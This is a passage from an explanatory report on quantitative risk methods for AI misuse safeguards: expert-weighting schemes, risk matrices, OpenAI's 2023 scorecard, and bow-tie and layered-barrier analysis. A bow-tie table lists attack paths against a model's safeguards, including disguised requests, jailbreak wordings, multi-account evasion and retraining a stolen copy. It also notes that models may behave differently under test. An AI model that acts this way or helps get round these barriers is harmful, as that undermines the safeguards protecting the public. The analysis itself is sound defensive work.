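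The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If A gives a 20% chance that the filter stops less than 75% of attempts, B gives 1% and C gives 5%, the panel's answer is 0.59 × 20% + 0.41 × 5%, or about 14%. Equal weights would have given 9%.

In practice, software chooses the cut-off, rather than the analyst fixing it at 0.05. The software tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, combines the experts who reach it, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. It keeps the cut-off that produces the best combined score. This can leave a single expert with all the weight, as happened in 15 of the 45 early studies that Cooke and Goossens collected.

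Their technical reason for having a cut-off is that experts who answer many questions can then expect the most weight only if they state what they really believe. Their reply to sponsors who dislike giving an expert zero weight is that the others have already contributed that expert's knowledge. The excluded expert also shows how robust the result would be if the panel lost a member.

One variant lets the weights change from question to question. An expert who knows little about a question can give a wide range, which lowers their information score and so their weight on that question. Cooke and Goossens report anecdotal evidence that this variant works better as experts get more training in stating probabilities.

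### How the weights do on new questions

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to children's health insurance. They scored each combination by multiplying its calibration by its information. Performance weights scored higher in every study except one, a panel of four experts on health insurance in Nebraska. On average (using the geometric mean), they scored 3.36 times as high as equal weights.

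That comparison favours performance weights, because the analysts used the same seed questions to choose the weights and to grade them. A fair test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. In a study with ten seed questions, they calculated the weights from eight and graded both combinations on the other two. They repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and averaged the results.

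| | Same questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weights won | 32 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Average ratio of their score to that of equal weights | 3.36 | 1.44 |

If performance weights and equal weights were equally good, performance weights would have only about one chance in a thousand of scoring higher in 26 or more of the 33 studies. But the results varied widely between studies. Performance weights scored more than seven times as high as equal weights in a study of errors by flight crews, and less than half as high in a San Diego study of surgical procedures. The calibration of the best expert predicted where performance weights would help, while the number of experts and the number of seed questions did not. This suggests that the method works mainly by finding one or two good experts.

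The remaining advantage comes entirely from narrower distributions. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke call this loss the "out-of-sample penalty". Cooke and colleagues later found the same pattern when they extended the analysis to 49 studies. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

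Colson and Cooke consider the loss small, since experts on the same panel commonly differ by a factor of 10,000. The loss may matter more to a company judging a safeguard. The verdict on the filter depends on the chance that it stops less than 75% of attempts, which is in the tail of the distribution. A narrower distribution with slightly worse calibration could make that chance look too small. A company that mainly wants to avoid approving a bad filter might reasonably choose equal weights, even though they score lower on average.

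Other researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights when they left out one seed question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it always shifts weight towards whoever answered the omitted question badly. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and the other gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so the combination gives each side a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives tails only a 32% chance. The analyst then scores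 that combination on the omitted tail. Over all ten tosses, this lowers the likelihood of the observed results to about a hundredth of what it is when both sides have a 50% chance.

The example shows that the bias exists, but not how much of the weaker result it explains. It is also an extreme case, with two experts who are wrong in opposite directions. Cooke has an interest in the outcome too, because he invented the method and co-wrote the main defence of it.

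### The dispute over weighting

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe published the best-known critique of the Classical Model. Their central objection, as Hanea and colleagues summarise it, is that stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure, so there is no sound basis for weighting them unequally. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that Bolger and Rowe had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experimental evidence could settle whether weighting is useful.

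Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences in experts' scores were luck. For each of their 49 studies, they made 1,000 simulated panels by shuffling the real experts' answers to each seed question among the members. Shuffling would make little difference if good scores were just luck, but if some experts were consistently better, it would mix their answers with worse ones and lower the high scores. The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, when luck would have produced two or three.

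This is good evidence that experts differ in skill on seed questions, which have known answers. It doesn't show that the same experts are better at the target question, which may call for different knowledge. Cooke and Goossens accept that performance weights would be in doubt if the differences disappeared outside the seed questions. They ask sponsors whether an expert who was overconfident and wrong on the seed questions should have as much influence as one who did well. Most sponsors would presumably say no if the seed questions resemble the target.

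Seed questions can be poorly chosen. In an early study of space debris, they were about how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years. Cooke and Goossens concede that this choice was unsuccessful, because the experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth when the numbers were erratic. In a study of Dutch property, the actual rents became available a year later, so the analysts could score the answers to the target questions too. On the seed and target questions together, the performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.82 and the equally weighted one 0.005. However, the analysts had used both sets of answers to calculate the weights, so this was not an independent test.

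Another objection is that ten or so questions are too few. Hemming and colleagues found that one extra true value outside an expert's range could reduce a calibration score from 0.93 to 0.53 on a 13-question test. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences and suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good. But the formula uses these differences to set the weights. In the example above, A has more weight than C only because A's calibration score is 0.83 and C's is 0.39. If the analyst treated both as equally well calibrated, C's higher information score would give C 60% of the weight, and the panel's estimated chance of a weak filter would fall from 14% to 11%. Ten questions seem enough to identify an expert like B, but not to rank A and C.

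The work involved is a more practical problem. Most of the early studies took one to three person-months. Cooke and colleagues reply that much of that time goes into writing precise questions, which any serious elicitation needs. They think it is a bigger problem to find analysts who understand the mathematics and can explain it to a sponsor.

Hemming and colleagues tested whether the Classical Model would improve on IDEA, using the estimates of the 58 Barrier Reef experts, who had worked in eight groups. Fewer than half of the individuals had calibration scores above 0.05. The typical group's calibration score was 0.36 with both equal weights and optimised performance weights. The performance-weighted distributions were more informative, which raised the typical combined score from 0.41 to between 0.50 and 0.60. The researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set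 them, so even this modest gain is probably too high. They conclude that performance weighting is not guaranteed to improve the results, and that seed questions are mainly useful for checking whether the chosen combination can be trusted.

Despite the dispute over equal weights, Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to them if the equally weighted combination is acceptably calibrated on the seed questions. A sponsor would still need seed questions to check its calibration.

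### Finding seed questions for AI hazards

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they concern the target subject or an adjacent one, and by whether the answer lies in the future or the past. Future answers are better, because nobody can look them up or remember them. For the filter, the four kinds might look like this:

| Subject and timing | Possible seed question | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
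| Same subject, future | What share of attacks will this filter stop in next month's outside test? | Best |
| Same subject, past | What share did it stop in last month's unpublished test? | Reasonable |
| Adjacent subject, future | What share will a filter for another kind of misuse stop next month? | Reasonable |
| Adjacent subject, past | What share did an email provider's spam filter miss last year? | Last resort |

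An AI company could probably write ten such questions about its filter, since it can run as many tests as it can afford. A related field has already produced a usable set: Cooke and Goossens also report a panel of 13 information-security experts with ten seed questions. On that panel, performance weights had slightly worse calibration than equal weights (0.71 against 0.80) but were much more informative.

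The people who know a filter best, however, often work for the company and may have seen the test results. Outside experts haven't seen them, but they may know too little about the system to give more than a generic guess, as with the space debris. The company also chooses which tests to use, so it could favour experts who share its optimism by picking tests in which the filter did well. An outside analyst could reduce this risk by choosing the questions before anyone has run the tests.

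Because attackers adapt, an expert who accurately estimates how last year's filter performed may still misjudge this year's. Questions about the future partly avoid this problem, but their answers have to arrive before the company decides on a release, which may be only weeks away. Hemming and colleagues had trouble finding questions about the Barrier Reef that monitoring would answer within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef heavily.

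Good seed questions about attackers are much harder to find. Skill at predicting test results is poor evidence that an expert can estimate how many serious misuse attempts will occur in a year. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions, when a study covers several disciplines. A panel of criminologists might predict next quarter's ransomware reports or the number of accounts the company will close for misuse. Those counts depend partly on who reports an attack and how hard the company looks for misuse, so they are still an imperfect measure of the number of serious attempts.

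The Classical Model is hard to apply to questions about serious harms, because the true answer is usually zero and the model needs three different quantiles from a continuous scale. An expert who expects no harms may want to answer zero for both the 5% and the 50% quantile, and the analyst then has to make up tiny numbers to separate them. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues changed two true values from zero to 0.000011, and the typical calibration score of the equally weighted groups rose from 0.36 to above 0.53. They recommend avoiding questions about counts that are often zero. For AI, that excludes many of the questions closest to the harms a company wants to prevent.

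Cooke and Goossens say that when no relevant seed questions exist, analysts should give up on rational consensus and aim for something less, such as a survey of the range of expert opinion. A company could therefore use performance weights for the filter and equal weights for the number of attempts. If it also published each expert's distribution for the attempts, readers could see whether the safeguards would still pass under the most pessimistic one.

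## Risk matrices

A panel of experts can take months to produce numbers for one safeguard, and a company may have dozens of hazards to compare. A risk matrix is much quicker, because each hazard needs only a likelihood category and a severity category. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) credits two standards with spreading the method: the US military's Standard 882C, and AS/NZS 4360:1999, a risk management standard from Australia and New Zealand. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) lists the World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) among later adopters.

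### Building and using a matrix

The designer divides each axis into bands, typically between three and eight according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. Together the bands must cover every possible outcome for the system. The designer then gives each cell a priority, usually shown as a colour, before anyone places a risk on the grid. Each colour has an action rule. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means the company should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means the company must mitigate it.

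Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces a matrix from Standard 882C:

| Frequency | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High | High |
| Probable | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Remote | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

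The company in the earlier example would have to define this grid's terms before using it to assess the filter and account monitoring. It might classify a serious harm as "critical" and define "probable" as 1 to 10 harms a year, "occasional" as 0.1 to 1, "remote" as 0.01 to 0.1 and "improbable" as anything lower. It would then rate the risk before and after mitigation.

| Barriers in place | Serious harms a year | Frequency band | Priority |
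|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Probable | High |
| Filter | 0.2 | Occasional | High |
| Filter and account monitoring | 0.04 | Remote | Medium |

If High is red and Medium is yellow, the company cannot release the model with the filter alone. It can release the model with both barriers, as long as it keeps monitoring the risk and looks for affordable ways to reduce it. These results match the company's tolerance of 0.1 harms a year only because the company set a boundary between two bands at exactly that value.

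The priorities poorly reflect how much each barrier contributes. The filter prevents 1.8 harms a year but leaves the priority at High, while monitoring prevents another 0.16 and lowers it to Medium. The single entry for the residual risk also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. If the analysts think the true figure is probably between 0.005 and 0.5, the range spans "improbable" to "occasional", and the priority could be Low, Medium or High.

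### How a smaller risk gets a higher priority

Cox asked when the colours on a grid agree with the size of the risks, calculated as likelihood times severity. The answer is easiest to see on a 3 × 3 grid with both axes running from 0 to 1 and divided at one third and two thirds. Designers often colour the high-likelihood, medium-severity cell red and the middle cell amber.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Usual colour |
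|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.68 (high) | 0.34 (medium) | 0.23 | Red |
| Risk B | 0.65 (medium) | 0.65 (medium) | 0.42 | Amber |

Risk B is almost twice as large as risk A, but the company would deal with A first. A is just above the bottom of both its bands, while B is near the top of both of its own.

The same reversal can happen on the military grid. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. The small spill has negligible severity, so it gets a Medium priority, and the larger one is at least marginal, so it gets a High. Over a week, though, the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times the larger spill.

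### Cox's three rules

Cox proposed three conditions that a sensible colouring should meet. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, explains the conditions and their consequences.

Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell, so a red cell and a green cell can never share an edge. Risks A and B lie on either side of one edge, where likelihood is two thirds. If the designer had coloured B's cell green, it would contain a larger risk than some in the red cell above it. The same problem arises at any edge between red and green. Risk grows along the edge, so a risk just inside the green cell at the high end is larger than one just inside the red cell at the low end. Red cells also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left-hand column. Those bands start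 at zero, so every cell in them includes risks close to zero, which are smaller than some green risks.

Betweenness requires that a small rise in both likelihood and severity never takes a risk straight from green to red. Any line that slopes upwards from a green cell to a red one must cross an amber cell. A 2 × 2 grid can't meet this condition, because a line can pass from green to red through the point where all four cells meet. The military matrix also fails, because a probable, negligible harm is Low priority, while a frequent, marginal harm, one cell up and to the right, is High.

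Consistent colouring requires equal risks to have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because curves of equal risk slope across the cells, whose edges are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore applied the condition only to red and green. A cell is green if some of its risks are as small as those in other green cells and none is as large as those in a red cell. The rule for red is the same with "small" and "large" swapped. A cell is amber if its risks overlap with those in both red and green cells, or if it lies between a red cell and a green cell.

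Only one 3 × 3 grid with three colours meets all three conditions. The numbers show the range of risks each cell can contain.

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | Green (0 to 0.33) | Amber (0.22 to 0.67) | Red (0.44 to 1) |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | Green (0 to 0.22) | Amber (0.11 to 0.44) | Amber (0.22 to 0.67) |
| 0 to ⅓ | Green (0 to 0.11) | Green (0 to 0.22) | Green (0 to 0.33) |

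A 4 × 4 grid also has only one permitted colouring, with green in the left column and bottom row, red in a block of four cells in the top right corner, and amber in between.

On the permitted 3 × 3 grid, risks A and B are both amber. The company no longer puts them in the wrong order, but it can't tell from their colours that B is larger. The grid still reverses other pairs. A risk whose likelihood and severity are both 0.34 is amber with a product of 0.12, while one with a likelihood of 0.99 and a severity of 0.32 is green with a product of 0.32. Cox's conditions guarantee only that red risks are larger than green ones.

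The permitted colouring is also a problem for assessing catastrophic risks. It makes a 30% chance of the worst harm on the scale green, which is acceptable under the usual action rule. This happens because the lowest likelihood band runs from impossible to one in three, and the designer must give the worst harm a single colour across that whole range.

### How many pairs a matrix can rank

If risks are spread evenly over the permitted 3 × 3 grid, the colours settle the order of only a few pairs.

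| Colours of two random risks | Share of pairs | What the colours show |
|---|---|---|
| One red, one green | 12% | The red risk is certainly larger |
| One amber, one red or green | 44% | The order is usually right but can be wrong |
| Both the same | 43% | Nothing about the order |

Cox estimates less than 10% of pairs for typical matrices. These shares depend on where the risks lie, and real risks are not spread evenly over a grid. An uneven spread could make a matrix much worse than the table suggests, or more useful, for example if nearly all of a company's hazards were either trivial or severe.

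### Worse than chance

Cox's worst case arises when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. An example is a 2 × 2 grid with likelihood and severity each divided at 0.5. Priority is low where both are low, high where both are high, and medium in the other two cells. Each hazard's likelihood in this example equals 0.75 minus its severity.

| Severity | Likelihood | Priority | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
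| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | Medium | 0.065 |

On this line, every medium-priority risk has a product below 0.125, and every low-priority risk has a product above it. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless", because anyone who used one to pick the larger of a medium-priority and a low-priority risk would be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

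Negative correlation between frequency and severity is probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk managers have already worked to make the most serious harms rare. AI misuse may follow the same pattern, with many people getting a model to write something offensive and very few attempting anything catastrophic. But Cox's example also needs the hazards to lie close to one particular line, which a negative correlation doesn't guarantee.

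Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on infections from blood transfusions. They did not use drinking water, where matrices are increasingly used, because it is hard to tell from monitoring data how many people fall ill, and outbreaks in rich countries are rare. For twelve infections, they took the frequency from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996 and judged the severity themselves on a scale from 10 to 100,000. They then placed each infection on a matrix with bands based on NHS criteria.

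Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the matrix made no errors between colours. Both infections rated medium had larger calculated risks than all ten rated low. However, the low group covered a thousandfold range of risks, from about 0.003 to 3. HIV, which is rare but deadly, was in the same category as a very common virus that does little harm.

The researchers found a reversal only after fitting a curve to the twelve infections and generating four invented points from it. Two of these points were rated medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, although one real infection rated low had a risk of 10 on the same curve. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case, and that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. The test was lenient because it used the same severity judgments to place the infections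 on the grid and to calculate their risks, so mistakes in those judgments could not show up as disagreements.

### Safeguards that leave no trace on the grid

A safeguard can cut a risk to a tenth of its previous level without moving it to a different cell of the matrix. On the 3 × 3 grid, for example, a likelihood of 0.30 and a likelihood of 0.03 are both in the bottom third of the likelihood scale.

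Designers can reduce this problem by making each band a fixed multiple of the one below. The likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the main dangers facing the country, rise by a factor of five, so a tenfold reduction normally moves a risk down at least one band. The exception is the lowest band, which covers everything below 0.2%, so a risk stays in it even if a safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%. A company would hope its most catastrophic risks fall in this band, and improvements there could matter more than anywhere else on the grid.

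Open-ended bands cause the same problem on the severity axis. JPT describes an oil industry matrix whose top category starts at $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout, would get the same score as a loss of $20 million. A response plan that saved the company $45 billion would therefore not change the rating.

Small changes near a boundary have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI company can afford one of two safeguards, each for a different hazard on the military grid:

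| Safeguard | Harms a year before | Harms a year after | Harms prevented | Change in priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.79 | High to High |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | High to Medium |

The first safeguard prevents about 26 times as many harms, but only the second moves a hazard out of the matrix's red zone. Cox therefore argues that a company cannot use matrix categories to decide how to spend its safety budget.

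Vague boundaries between ranks add to the problem. Krisper describes the scale that car engineers use to rate how often drivers meet a dangerous situation. One rank covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur at least once a month for an average driver, so it is unclear where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs. In a borderline case, choosing the lower rank can reduce the safety level that a component has to meet, which Krisper says can halve the development effort, so an engineer with a deadline has an obvious reason to choose it.

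### Scores and arbitrary rankings

Many organisations number the bands and multiply the two numbers to get a risk score. Krisper objects that the numbers only show an order, so their product has no clear meaning.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, whose work the JPT article summarises, showed that the ranking can depend on which end of the scale gets the number 1. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and selected 30 that presented risk matrices as good practice and gave a worked example. In 25 of these, a higher score meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score did. Reversing the numbers looks harmless, but it can change which risk comes first:

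| | Likelihood × severity, 5 is worst | Likelihood × severity, 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Risk C | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Risk D | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| First priority | D (higher score) | C (lower score) |

According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold presented a drilling example in which severe losses ranked ahead of a blowout, but reversing the scoring scale changed the order.

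The three researchers also varied the width of the bands by keeping the first band on each axis fixed and using a multiplier to set the size of the others. In most versions, small changes in the multiplier could change the ranking considerably. Designers have no scientific method for choosing the bands, and many copy them from a company manual. Most of the 30 papers also had illogically coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

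Anyone who wants a risk to look smaller can move the boundaries between likelihood categories. If the AI company's residual risk came out at 0.12 harms a year, the company could move the line between "occasional" and "remote" from 0.1 to 0.15, and the priority would fall from High to Medium. This would have the same effect as raising the risk tolerance, but it would look like an administrative change.

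### What readers understand

Even a well-designed matrix is useful only if people can read it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with samples that matched the UK population by age and sex. Participants saw two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks a local government had reduced more. The bands rose by a factor of five, as in the National Risk Register.

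In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,426 people to one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text.

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix whose cells grow with the risk | 7.75 |
| Text only | 7.21 |

Only the design with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small. People in every group got fewer than half the comparisons right.

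The second experiment had 1,273 participants and also varied the labels on the bands. Some people saw the bands labelled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each band was five times as great as the last. The average score was 7.61 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.39 with the 1 to 625 labels, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The effect remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the labels.

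The labels mattered much more than the grid. One group that read text with the multiplying labels averaged 10.91, while a comparable group that saw a standard matrix labelled 1 to 5 averaged 7.60. The best group, at 11.05, had the multiplying labels, growing cells and explanations along the axes. Matrices may work better in professional use than these results suggest, since most participants had no experience with them and each grid showed only one or two risks. However, professionals have a harder task when a grid shows thirty risks.

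Colour can also mislead readers. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, describes studies in which people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people showed this bias most often, which is worrying because they are also the most likely to use matrices at work. The leaflet doesn't give the size of the effect. If the effect is large, many safety teams would choose the second safeguard in the example above, which prevents 0.03 harms a year instead of 0.79. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out of a matrix that is meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

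### The case for keeping them

In *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023), the risk consultant Julian Talbot argues that critics mostly attack bad matrices used in isolation. He says competent assessors first gather evidence from sources such as historical data, threat assessments and Delphi panels, then use the matrix to set out the results. Spending is decided later, during evaluation. He adds that a matrix can also keep a workshop focused, and that a full quantitative study of mundane hazards such as lifting boxes would waste time.

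Another complaint is that people avoid the ends of a scale. Douglas Hubbard, a critic of matrices, found that 75% of the scores chosen in information technology projects were 3 or 4. Talbot replies that we should expect risks to cluster in the middle, because organisations have already dealt with likely disasters and don't bother to record trivial harms. Both explanations fit the scores, and telling them apart would require comparing the scores with what later happened.

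There is little evidence on whether risk matrices improve decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that they improve risk management decisions, and Talbot concedes that there is little research on their benefits. Talbot points out that many successful organisations use matrices, but unsuccessful ones may use them just as often. Experiments by Sutherland and colleagues modestly support matrices as a way to present information. In the second experiment, which added some easier questions, people given a standard matrix averaged 13.99 out of 24, compared with 12.90 for people given text. None of this evidence shows whether teams make better decisions when they discuss hazards using a matrix rather than a list.

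Risk matrices are easier to test when the events they cover are frequent. Weather services issue warnings based on matrices and soon learn whether the forecast weather occurred. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) note that forecasters have lacked objective ways to check such warnings, and propose a framework for evaluating them consistently. An AI company could take a similar approach to minor misuse that occurs every week, but not to harms it hopes will never happen.

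The case for using risk matrices to screen hazards is stronger than the case for using them to rank hazards. A company with 200 possible hazards has to decide which ones to send to an expert panel, and the transfusion data suggest that a matrix can separate risks that differ greatly in size. A screen does the most damage when it marks a serious hazard green, because nobody will look at that hazard again. The permitted 3 × 3 colouring marks a 30% chance of the worst harm green, so a cautious company would send every hazard in the most severe column for further analysis, whatever its colour.

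A matrix is much less suitable for the final judgment that safeguards are adequate. By then the company in the example has an estimate of 0.04 harms a year, a range around it and a tolerance of 0.1, and converting these to "Medium" only discards information. Users also cannot add up ratings to find out whether several low risks amount to a medium one, according to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues. Ten hazards at 0.04 harms a year would each be Medium, and the grid would not show that their total is 0.4. Krisper would replace matrices altogether with estimated ranges and simulation. That is sound advice when a company can get the estimates, though the result would be no better than the experts who supplied them.

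### OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an early AI company safety policy, used risk ratings of this kind. Its scorecard had four levels, from low to critical, for each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and improve itself without people. OpenAI has since revised the framework and its thresholds.

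The company planned to score each model twice in every category. For the score before mitigation, it would test versions without safeguards, including some that it had specially trained for the misuse in question. For the score after mitigation, it would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards. An action rule applied to the second score, as in this simplified version for cybersecurity:

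| Level | What the model can do | Rule if this is the level after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help with side tasks such as translation, but not with the attack itself | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Make skilled attackers much faster, for example by halving the time for key tasks | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Develop valuable new attacks on well-defended targets without human help | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
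| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in any software without human help | OpenAI may do neither, except for work that improves safety |

If a model had a high score before mitigation, OpenAI also had to tighten its security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision after advice from an internal safety group, and the board could reverse it.

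The scorecard had the categories, the two ratings and the action rules of a risk matrix, but no separate axis for likelihood. Its levels mostly described what a model could do, which is only one part of a risk. This avoided the reversals that come from multiplying two rough categories, but it left the scorecard without a direct estimate of how often harm would occur. The levels were also wide. In cybersecurity, a model that doubled an attacker's speed and one that could almost develop new attacks alone would both be rated medium. OpenAI called its levels and thresholds speculative.

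The score after mitigation is hard to interpret when a safeguard works only some of the time. Suppose a model scores high for cybersecurity risk and a filter stops 90% of attempts to misuse it. The other 10% of attempts still get a high level of help. If OpenAI scored the model by its typical response, it could rate the model medium and release it. If OpenAI scored the worst response testers could obtain, as its promise to test for the "worst known case" suggests, the model would stay high even if the filter stopped 99.9% of attempts. The framework did not specify how often a safeguard had to work to lower a score from high to medium.

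## Bow-tie diagrams and layered barriers

OpenAI's 2023 scorecard rated a model before and after mitigation, but it didn't show how the safeguards brought the rating down. A bow-tie diagram places each safeguard on the path it should block, showing which paths have several barriers, which have only one, and what could defeat each barrier.

### A bow-tie for AI misuse

The analyst starts from a hazard and chooses a central event, usually the moment when people have lost control of the hazard but nobody has yet been harmed. If the hazard is a model's ability to write working attack code, the central event could be that someone planning a ransomware attack gets such code from the model. The table gives the causes and consequences of this event, with the barriers on each path. Koessler and Schuett describe bow-ties that also include escalation factors, conditions that weaken a barrier or make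 it fail.

| Side | Path | Barriers | Escalation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attacker disguises the request as security testing | Refusal training, misuse classifier | Somebody publishes a wording that works |
| Cause | An attacker spreads the work over many accounts | Identity checks, account monitoring | Criminals sell stolen identities cheaply |
| Cause | A thief copies the model and runs it elsewhere | Access controls on the model's files | An employee with access takes a bribe |
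| Consequence | The attack locks a firm's files | Backups | The backups are on the same network |
| Consequence | Other criminals get the code | Warnings to software makers, who issue a fix | Firms install the fix late |

The choice of central event determines which barriers prevent it and which help people recover from it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, sketches a bow-tie whose central event is an AI providing information on how to make bioweapons. It lists censoring the model's outputs as a reactive barrier, meaning one that acts after the event. But censoring works only before the user sees the answer, so it belongs on the left, with the preventive barriers. A company that put it on the right might believe it could still contain the damage after the information was out.

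### A fault tree and an event tree

The left side of a bow-tie is a simplified fault tree. To draw a fault tree, an analyst works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes and joins them with AND and OR gates. Any of the three causes in the table could lead to the central event, so an OR gate joins them. The disguised request succeeds only if refusal training and the classifier both fail, so an AND gate joins those failures.

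Touzet and colleagues recommend using the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the event. A disguised request has to get past two barriers, but a thief has to get past only the access controls, so the company should examine theft first unless its access controls are much stronger than its other barriers. A full fault tree can also show causes that are dangerous only in combination, such as a leaked password and a disabled alarm. A bow-tie usually leaves such combinations out because it gives each cause its own line.

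The right side is an event tree, which runs forwards from the central event through a series of questions, usually yes-or-no ones. Suppose 25% of the people who get attack code use it to break into a firm, and 20% of those firms have no usable backup. Then 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, of these cases end in serious harm, which is the share in the running example. If only 10% of the firms lacked a usable backup, the share would fall to 2.5%, halving the risk.

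Analysts can leave the diagram as a drawing or assign a probability to each step. Murray and colleagues explain that analysts can use these probabilities to calculate a figure from the two trees, such as the yearly chance of a particular failure.

### What counts as a barrier

A bow-tie diagram can look reassuring simply because it shows many barriers. To guard against this, process-safety engineers, who work on chemical plants and refineries, count a measure as a barrier only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective barrier can stop the sequence of events by itself when it works as designed. An independent barrier still works when the original cause is present and other barriers have failed. An auditable barrier is one that somebody can inspect or test to confirm that it still works.

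Many useful safety activities are not barriers by this standard. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, stops an attacker only if someone then fixes what the testers found. The fix is therefore the barrier and red teaming is a way to audit it, although both *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* and Touzet and colleagues list red teaming as a preventive barrier.

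Three common AI safeguards meet the criteria to different degrees:

| Safeguard | Effective? | Independent? | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Against plain requests, less so against skilled disguise | No, if a thief can retrain a stolen copy to comply | Partly, because a model may behave differently in tests |
| Misuse classifier | Against misuse that resembles its training examples | Only if its blind spots differ from the model's | Yes, by running recorded attacks through it |
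| Account monitoring | Only if staff act before the attacker has finished | No, if it relies on the classifier's alerts | Partly, because nobody can count the cases that everyone missed |

The classifier comes closest to passing, but its independence depends on how the company built it. If engineers trained the classifier and the model's refusals on the same set of known attacks, a disguise not in that set could get past both.

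Account monitoring works only if someone detects the misuse, decides what to do and closes the account in time. If an attacker needs two hours and staff review alerts the next morning, monitoring doesn't block that attack, though it may block the next one. If staff look only at accounts the classifier has flagged, they will never examine an attacker it missed, so the bow-tie would show the classifier and monitoring as two barriers when they amount to one.

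### Multiplying the layers

Layer of protection analysis calculates how often a single path through the bow-tie leads to harm. The analyst estimates how often the path starts and how likely each barrier is to fail when needed, known as its probability of failure on demand. Multiplying these figures gives the frequency of the harm, which the analyst compares with the maximum tolerable frequency. Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, operators miss the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. The tank would then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

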